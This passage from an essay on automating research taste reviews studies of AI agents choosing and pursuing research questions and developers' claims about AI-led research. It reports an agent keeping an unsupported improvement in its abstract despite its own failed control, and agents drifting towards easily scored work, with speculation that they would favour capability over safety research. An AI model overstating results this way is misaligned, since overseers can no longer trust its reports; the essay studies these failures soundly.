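Both readings predict that a learned judge will agree with experts on familiar kinds of question. They differ on questions that people have not ranked, and most of all on cases where the judge and the experts disagree. If the judge only reproduces the community's taste, those disagreements should mostly be its mistakes. If it has learned something about what makes a question worth pursuing, some questions that it rates highly and experts rate poorly should turn out well, and more often than questions that experts rate highly and it rates poorly.

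Pastorek's software left thousands of graph theory conjectures that nobody had ranked for value, which could serve to test the learned judge. The judge and a group of experts could rank them separately, and a third ranking could use a simple measure of fashion, such as the number of recent papers about the quantities in each conjecture. Mathematicians would then receive a random selection without the rankings, so that a high rank couldn't attract extra effort. Some years later, other mathematicians who didn't know the rankings would assess whether each proof or refutation had helped to settle a different question. If the judge did no better than the measure of fashion, it would have learned popularity. If it matched the experts, it would have learned their taste well enough to apply it to new material. There would be evidence that it could correct the experts only if its rankings held up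 well where the two disagreed.

A cheaper trial is possible in machine learning. Trehan and Chopra found 24 pairs in which at least four models preferred a direction that the authors had not recommended. Independent teams could carry out both directions in each pair with the same budget, and reviewers who didn't know the source of either could compare the results. The sample is small, and the results would depend partly on the teams' skill, but the trial would test the models' preferences against the results of the research instead of another record of human preferences.

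People would still assess the results in both trials. This is unavoidable if Larson and Van Cleemput are right that the value of mathematics can only be learned from those who do and use it. But the assessors would evaluate what a question led to after the work was done, while the judge would have had to choose the question beforehand.

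## AI systems said to choose their own research questions

A trained judge only ranks questions that somebody else has written. Developers say that some recent systems find research questions as well as answer them. These systems consist of AI agents, which are language models that can search, write code and run experiments over many steps.

The seven decisions in automated conjecturing apply to these systems with small changes. The field becomes a research area, the quantities become what the experiments measure, and the examples become the data and models they use. The target is the research question, the candidates are the ideas an agent considers, and the filter is whatever makes it drop an idea. The final pick is the choice of which results to report. An agent can make some of these decisions while people make the rest.

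### Five runs without a set question

In earlier demonstrations of automated research, people chose the area and which results to show. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, set only a broad area, let an agent write and choose the question, and reported every run in a series of five. The agent, OpenAI's coding tool Codex running the model gpt-6.1-sol, had 12 hours on a laptop to draft a paper, then two hours to respond to a review by Claude Opus 5.5, which reran the study. Nobody gave the agent research advice after the start.

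The instructions still settled a good deal. They ran to about 7,300 words, with another 2,400 on how to find a question, and they hinted at societal problems that the agent could study with open data. The procedure for finding a question had four main steps:

1. Write down the first three questions that come to mind. These can score at most 2 out of 5 for non-obviousness.
2. List at least six computing technologies that became possible around 2024 or later. For each, look outside computer science for people who could not make some judgement without it. Write at least 12 questions, with no more than a third from any one technology or field.
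3. Put each question through six checks. For example, the answer must not follow from definitions, there must be public data to check the AI's judgements against, and each possible answer must change somebody's decision.
4. Score every question on seven scales, ask a different model to criticise the top five, and select by the total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability.

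A person wrote these rules and the agent applied them, much as HR applied measures that Colton had written. HR calculated its scores from formulas, whereas the agent used its own judgement to score impact or novelty.

The five runs produced 77 candidates, all about society or the environment. The agents chose these questions:

- whether satellite data can screen for one-year changes in tree cover in the United States
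- how much forecasts for single places reveal about the chance that several places pass a temperature threshold together
- how to sample locations again to estimate changes in the diversity of Swiss crops
- how the placing of training points affects the mapping of small American wetlands
- whether satellite data help to match wetlands that have similar water patterns

Four of the five studies used satellite embeddings, which are an AI model's numerical summaries of what satellites recorded at each place over a year. One set of these, AlphaEarth, was on the list of technologies in all five runs, although no run had access to the others. The last two studies also used the same inventory of wetlands.

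Fujimura traces this clustering partly to the procedure and partly to the model. A question had to involve a recent technology whose outputs the agent could use and whose judgements it could check against public data, and few resources meet both conditions. In the last run, the agent dropped the second-highest-scoring question, whether software that separates sounds preserves faint bird calls, because it could not access the software's trained model. The rule that no technology could supply more than a third of the questions applied only within a run, so all five runs could return to the same source. Criticism from the second model changed how the agent measured or compared things in every run, but never which question it chose.

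Development runs before the series suggest how much the choice of area affected the candidate questions. When the instructions set the field as computer science, seven of one run's 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, which resembled the limits that the instructions had placed on the run itself. In the next run, Fujimura removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems and open data, and 14 of the 15 candidates were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so this is not a controlled comparison. The candidates also depended on the model. Given instructions in Japanese, Claude Opus 5.5 used Japanese institutions and data in 14 of its 15 candidates, while gpt-6.1-sol used them in none.

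This supports the view that people's choices before a run shape its results, as they did for the conjecture programs. But the suggestion took one sentence and no expertise in wetlands or crops, so it is hard to say it showed much taste. It is also unclear whether the agent needed the suggestion, because the only run without a suggested area also had no procedure for choosing a question. That run finished in about 12 minutes with a calculation in probability.

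Nobody has yet established whether the questions were good. Two other AI models, which saw only the finished papers, gave them average scores of 5.4 and 4.1 out of 10, with low marks for novelty and generality. In 19 of the 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. No human reviewers have rated the papers. Fujimura also discloses departing from the original plan by counting the pilot run after seeing three later results. According to the paper, the weakest point is still choosing a question whose answer matters and is not fixed in advance.

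### What agents pursue when people set the question

Even when people set the main question, agents have to choose which parts of it to pursue. Station is an environment in which several agents propose directions, run experiments, and publish papers for one another. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave six agents the main question from each of three papers presented at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They withheld the findings, cut off web access, and counted how many of the findings the agents rediscovered.

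| Question | Findings rediscovered |
|---|---|
| Does an AI agent trained to push boxes form internal plans? | 75.8% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% |
| How do recurrent networks, which process inputs in sequence, store information about time? | 41.9% |

The average score was 62.7 per cent, while two other research systems averaged between 14.4 and 20.6 per cent. The paper on planning came out in 2025, about a year before the release of at least two of the three models behind the agents, so its findings may have been in their training data. The other two systems used some of the same models and scored much lower, so memory alone can't explain the gap. The score was lowest on the question that left the agents the most freedom, because they had to train their own networks.

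To see what the agents would pursue beyond the published findings, Du and Chung took 24 of the agents' proposals on the planning question that did not overlap with those findings. One of the published paper's authors gave 75 per cent of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they dwelt on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. This single judge, who was either Chung or one of his co-authors on that paper, may have favoured its approach. The 24 also exclude every proposal that led towards a published finding, so the agents' proposals as a whole were probably better.

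The agents also tended to work where they could easily measure progress, a habit known as the streetlight effect. On the question about time, they often tried to improve the networks' memory, which gave them a clear score, and paid less attention to explaining how the networks forget. Du and Chung had tried to counter this habit by having a supervising agent hold each of the others to its chosen direction for at least 60 turns, refusing nearly every request to switch. They also had each agent review its own work every 50 turns as an outside human expert would, with prompts such as whether the expert would find its ideas interesting.

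Without these two mechanisms, the share of findings rediscovered on the planning question fell from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent. Du and Chung removed both at once, so they can't tell which one mattered. The supervisor was not allowed to suggest topics, so people contributed a general research habit here rather than knowledge of the field. A rule of that sort is some evidence that research taste can be mechanized, provided it also works on other questions.

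Du and Chung also gave the agents two questions with no particular paper to rediscover. One concerned subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait, such as a preference for cats, to another through training data that seem unrelated, such as lists of digits. The agents found that the trait transferred best when the adjustable part of the second model was a medium size, which matched a paper by other researchers. They also restored transfer at large sizes by training only the early layers, a finding Du and Chung believe is new. But people had chosen the topic and pointed the agents towards testing the training settings, and Du and Chung picked out the interesting findings by hand.

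Another experiment tested the effect of one researcher's taste. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents run simulated experiments on how a four-legged robot finds its way among obstacles. They ran the same loop twice across eleven lines of research, once with a stored profile of a researcher's preferences, which the agents consulted at four points where they had to choose a direction, and once without it. The agents refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses in both versions, and the best trained robot controller came from the version without the profile. Only the agents with the profile explored ways of adapting a controller after training, which produced the highest score of any existing controller that they did not retrain.

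The profile therefore changed where the agents looked but didn't make them better at the task. Zhang and colleagues had chosen that task, and they fixed the robot's sensors, the training conditions and the scoring formula, which gave two thirds of its weight to results in rooms more crowded than those used in training. A score like this can't measure whether the extra directions were worth exploring for any other reason.

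### What OpenAI and Anthropic claim

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

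OpenAI also classified its coding agents' text by phase of research, using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI whose first phase is deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text. This is weak evidence about who decides, and less informative than the company's direct statement, because a decision can take one sentence while the resulting code takes thousands of lines.

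At least one of OpenAI's large claims in mathematics concerns a question that people had supplied. Du and Chung cite a prompt that OpenAI published for a proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, which mathematicians posed in the 1970s. The conjecture states that in any graph where removing a single edge never disconnects anything, some collection of cycles uses every edge exactly twice.

Anthropic says its model Claude now "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, but this claim is easy to misread. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the company rated its work on another Epoch AI scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Leads" is AL4, meaning Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL3, which Anthropic calls "collaborates", the model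 does large pieces of work under close direction. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, only AL5 includes identifying the problem, and Anthropic said that none of the work it measured had reached that level. People may therefore have chosen every problem in the 26 per cent of work that Claude led, but the figure doesn't prove that they did. A high-level prompt could name a precise fault to repair or ask Claude to find something worth improving, and both could be rated at the same level. Anthropic based its ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the lack of standard methods for such measurements and the risk in using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

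In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue. Its main example is an experiment on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured progress from the weak model's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of that gap in a week. Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

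Anthropic also tested smaller choices, made within investigations that researchers had already decided to pursue. It took 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and its best of April 2026 won 64 per cent. Anthropic says this is not a like-for-like comparison. The human choice had gone wrong in every case, so a sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. The rise over five months is therefore better evidence of progress than the 64 per cent itself.

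The company concludes that taste may be "just another AI capability" that models lack for a while and then acquire. It also concludes that most progress in AI is incremental, so research could speed up a great deal even if Claude never has good taste. If the second conclusion is right, developers could automate most of their research without settling whether taste can be mechanized.

### Carrying out research and choosing it

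Both companies describe people choosing the research questions and AI carrying out the research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents only on carrying it out. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. One question was about the personas that language models take on and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble the data it was built for. The team worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches.

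Each agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing credits. The original authors then graded each paper as conference reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. Both authors noted that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. The agents then had trouble deciding which of these ideas to keep. The persona agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five because its first method had given some positive results. It never returned to the other methods. The second agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that they did not work, and concluded that none would. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen,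 called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

The agents sent drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. But the AI reviewer listed serious faults among minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing direction. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

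Of the seven decisions, the agents were fairly good at generating candidates and poor at filtering them. Investigating an open-ended question involves so many choices about what to test, what to believe and when to start again that handing over the question means handing over more than execution. The developers' division of labour works for well-defined tasks, but Kirgis and colleagues show that it fails when the task is a research question.

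This is a small study. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already spent months on a different approach to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent system and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, however, and the team plans to test some of them.

| Decision | Fujimura | Du and Chung, rediscovery tasks | Kirgis and colleagues |
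|---|---|---|---|
| Field | person set a broad area | person | person |
| Quantities | agent | agent | agent |
| Examples | agent, from public data | both | agent |
| Target | agent | person | person |
| Generation of candidates | agent, by a person's procedure | agent | agent |
| Filter | agent, with a person's checks | agent, with a person's prompts | agent |
| Final pick | nobody; all five runs reported | agent | agent |

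All five of Fujimura's runs ended in a complete paper that AI reviewers rated at or near workshop level, while both papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed. One likely reason is that Fujimura's agents could choose questions they were able to finish, and were instructed to check for that, while the other agents had to work on somebody else's question. The graders also differed. One of the AI reviewing tools recommended accepting early drafts of papers whose final versions the human experts rejected, so human experts may not agree with a favourable rating from AI reviewers.

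### How far the lesson of the conjecture programs carries over

Conjecture-making programs worked with exact quantities and could check a candidate against stored examples with little computation, and a bad choice did little harm. These conditions hold only in parts of AI research.

A single counterexample refutes a bound, and a program can search a large collection of graphs for one. Some problems in AI can be checked in a similar way. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up a small training program that must still pass fixed correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. On problems like this, a program can generate many ideas and use a quick check to reject the bad ones.

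Many open questions in AI ask whether something exists, so a failed attempt doesn't refute them the way a counterexample refutes a mathematical conjecture. Nguyen asked whether some signal could reveal a change in the data, and six failed signals don't rule out a seventh. The agent treated its failures as counterexamples. Applying the truth test in the Dalmatian heuristic to this question would repeat the mistake, because it would reject a good idea when its first version failed. This is a reason against automating the choice of AI research questions with the filters that worked in mathematics.

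The radius of a graph is the same every time a computer calculates it, but a model's benchmark score can change when somebody retrains the model from a different random starting point. This variation undermines both Dalmatian tests. Suppose a new training method is exactly as good as an old one, and chance decides which scores higher on each of ten benchmarks. The new method will beat the old one on at least one benchmark with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9 per cent, so it nearly always passes the significance test. Now suppose the new method is better and has an 80 per cent chance of winning on each benchmark. If the truth test requires it to win on all ten, it passes with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent.

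Repeated trials and controls both reduce this problem, though repeated trials take more resources. In the last of Fujimura's runs, satellite data seemed to improve the matching of wetlands, but shuffled satellite data changed the results just as much. The agent had planned this control itself, yet it still reported the improvement in its abstract until the reviewer objected.

Besides being noisy, many measurements in AI are only proxies for what they are meant to measure. In the persona study, the agent's own AI reviewer asked how a fixed list of words could measure verbosity rather than topic. A program that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will also keep those that score well because of such a flaw. Programs in mathematics avoid this problem because they can't mismeasure a quantity, though they can still choose a useless one.

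Some of Graffiti's false conjectures took up only a few days of mathematicians' time, though TxGraffiti's false conjectures on zero forcing took up much more. In AI research, a poorly chosen experiment uses up computing power as well as time. When researchers can run only a few experiments, they need good judgement beforehand. Taste therefore matters more there than in automated conjecturing, and a program that lacks it does more damage.

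Agents are also reducing the human time that experiments take, which could make AI research more like mathematics. If a laboratory could try every plausible idea, choosing among them beforehand would matter less. But someone would still have to judge the results, and Kirgis and colleagues say an expert needs days to grade an agent's paper in depth. Fajtlowicz, by contrast, could sort a long list of conjectures in minutes.

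One difference makes taste easier to automate in AI research than in mathematics. An AI developer finds out whether an idea improved its models much sooner than Graffiti's users learned which conjectures mathematicians took up, and it has records of failed attempts. Anthropic's 129 detours came from such records. A model could learn things from them that it can't learn from citation counts, at least about the kinds of decision the developer's researchers make.

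Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, has fewer of these advantages. Anthropic could score its experiment on supervision only because it already knew the correct answers. The experiment stands in for supervising a model on questions whose answers people don't know, where nobody could compute that score. Mistakes can also do more than waste effort. Believing a false bound on a graph does little harm, but developers might rely on a safety method that only appears to work.

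This doesn't apply to all alignment research. Many experiments use small models and have clear outcomes, and agents may soon choose well among those. In the persona study, the agent found something its reviewers thought potentially interesting. Training a model on harmful material can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, but training it on the style of such material alone did not. But work on making models more capable usually comes with a score, and the agents in Station drifted towards the part of their question that had one. If agents with the same habit chose a laboratory's research questions, they would probably favour making models more capable over finding out whether those models are safe.
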